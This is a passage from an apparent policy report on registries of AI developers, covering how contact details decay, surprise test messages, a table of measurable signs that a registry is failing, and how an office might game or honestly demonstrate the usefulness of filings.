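Contact details can go out of date within two years, though. If each contact person has a 20% chance of leaving the job in a given year, the chance that a particular contact has left after two years is 36%, and the chance that all three of a developer's contacts have left is about 4.7%. Among ten developers, there would be a 38% chance that at least one had lost all three contacts. With yearly renewal, as in Illinois, that chance would be about 8% just before renewal. These figures assume that people leave independently,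 but a reorganisation could remove all three at once.

Yearly renewal would help, but a test message every three months would help more and take almost no effort. It should go out without warning, including at night, because an emergency may not happen in office hours.

### Signs that a registry is failing

A failing registry can look fine to outsiders if every company is listed and meets every deadline. The table lists signs of failure that an official could measure, and innocent explanations to rule out first.

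| Sign | What to measure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Copied filings | Share of answers identical to last year's, and known changes that they missed | Little has changed |
| Unanswered questions | Questions still open after 30 days | The question was unclear |
| No questions at all | Filings that officials accepted without asking anything | The filing was simple |
| News arrives first | Models and incidents that officials learned of from the press | The filing was not yet due |
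| Dead contacts | Test messages that nobody answered | A recent change of staff |
| Answers that don't fit the form | Growth in notes, exceptions and "not applicable" | New technology has overtaken the question |
| Stalled changes | Proposed corrections to the form that have waited more than a year | The proposal was poor |
| No decision rests on a filing | Audits, rule changes, warnings and emergency calls that used one | A quiet year |

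The BWC system shows several of these signs. Governments reuse old returns, nobody routinely asks questions about them, and proposed corrections have been pending for years. It is harder to say whether any important decision has depended on a return, because governments seldom reveal what persuaded them.

An office whose superiors watch these figures can improve some of them without improving the registry. It could send every company an easy question and report a perfect reply rate, or reject identical answers so that companies reword them. The use of filings in decisions is harder to fake. Once a year, the head of the office could list its most important decisions and describe how each would have differed without the filings. New York could include a summary in the annual report that its office must publish from 2028. If a question has not helped with any decision or investigation for three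 years, and nobody would need the answer in an emergency, the office should remove it.
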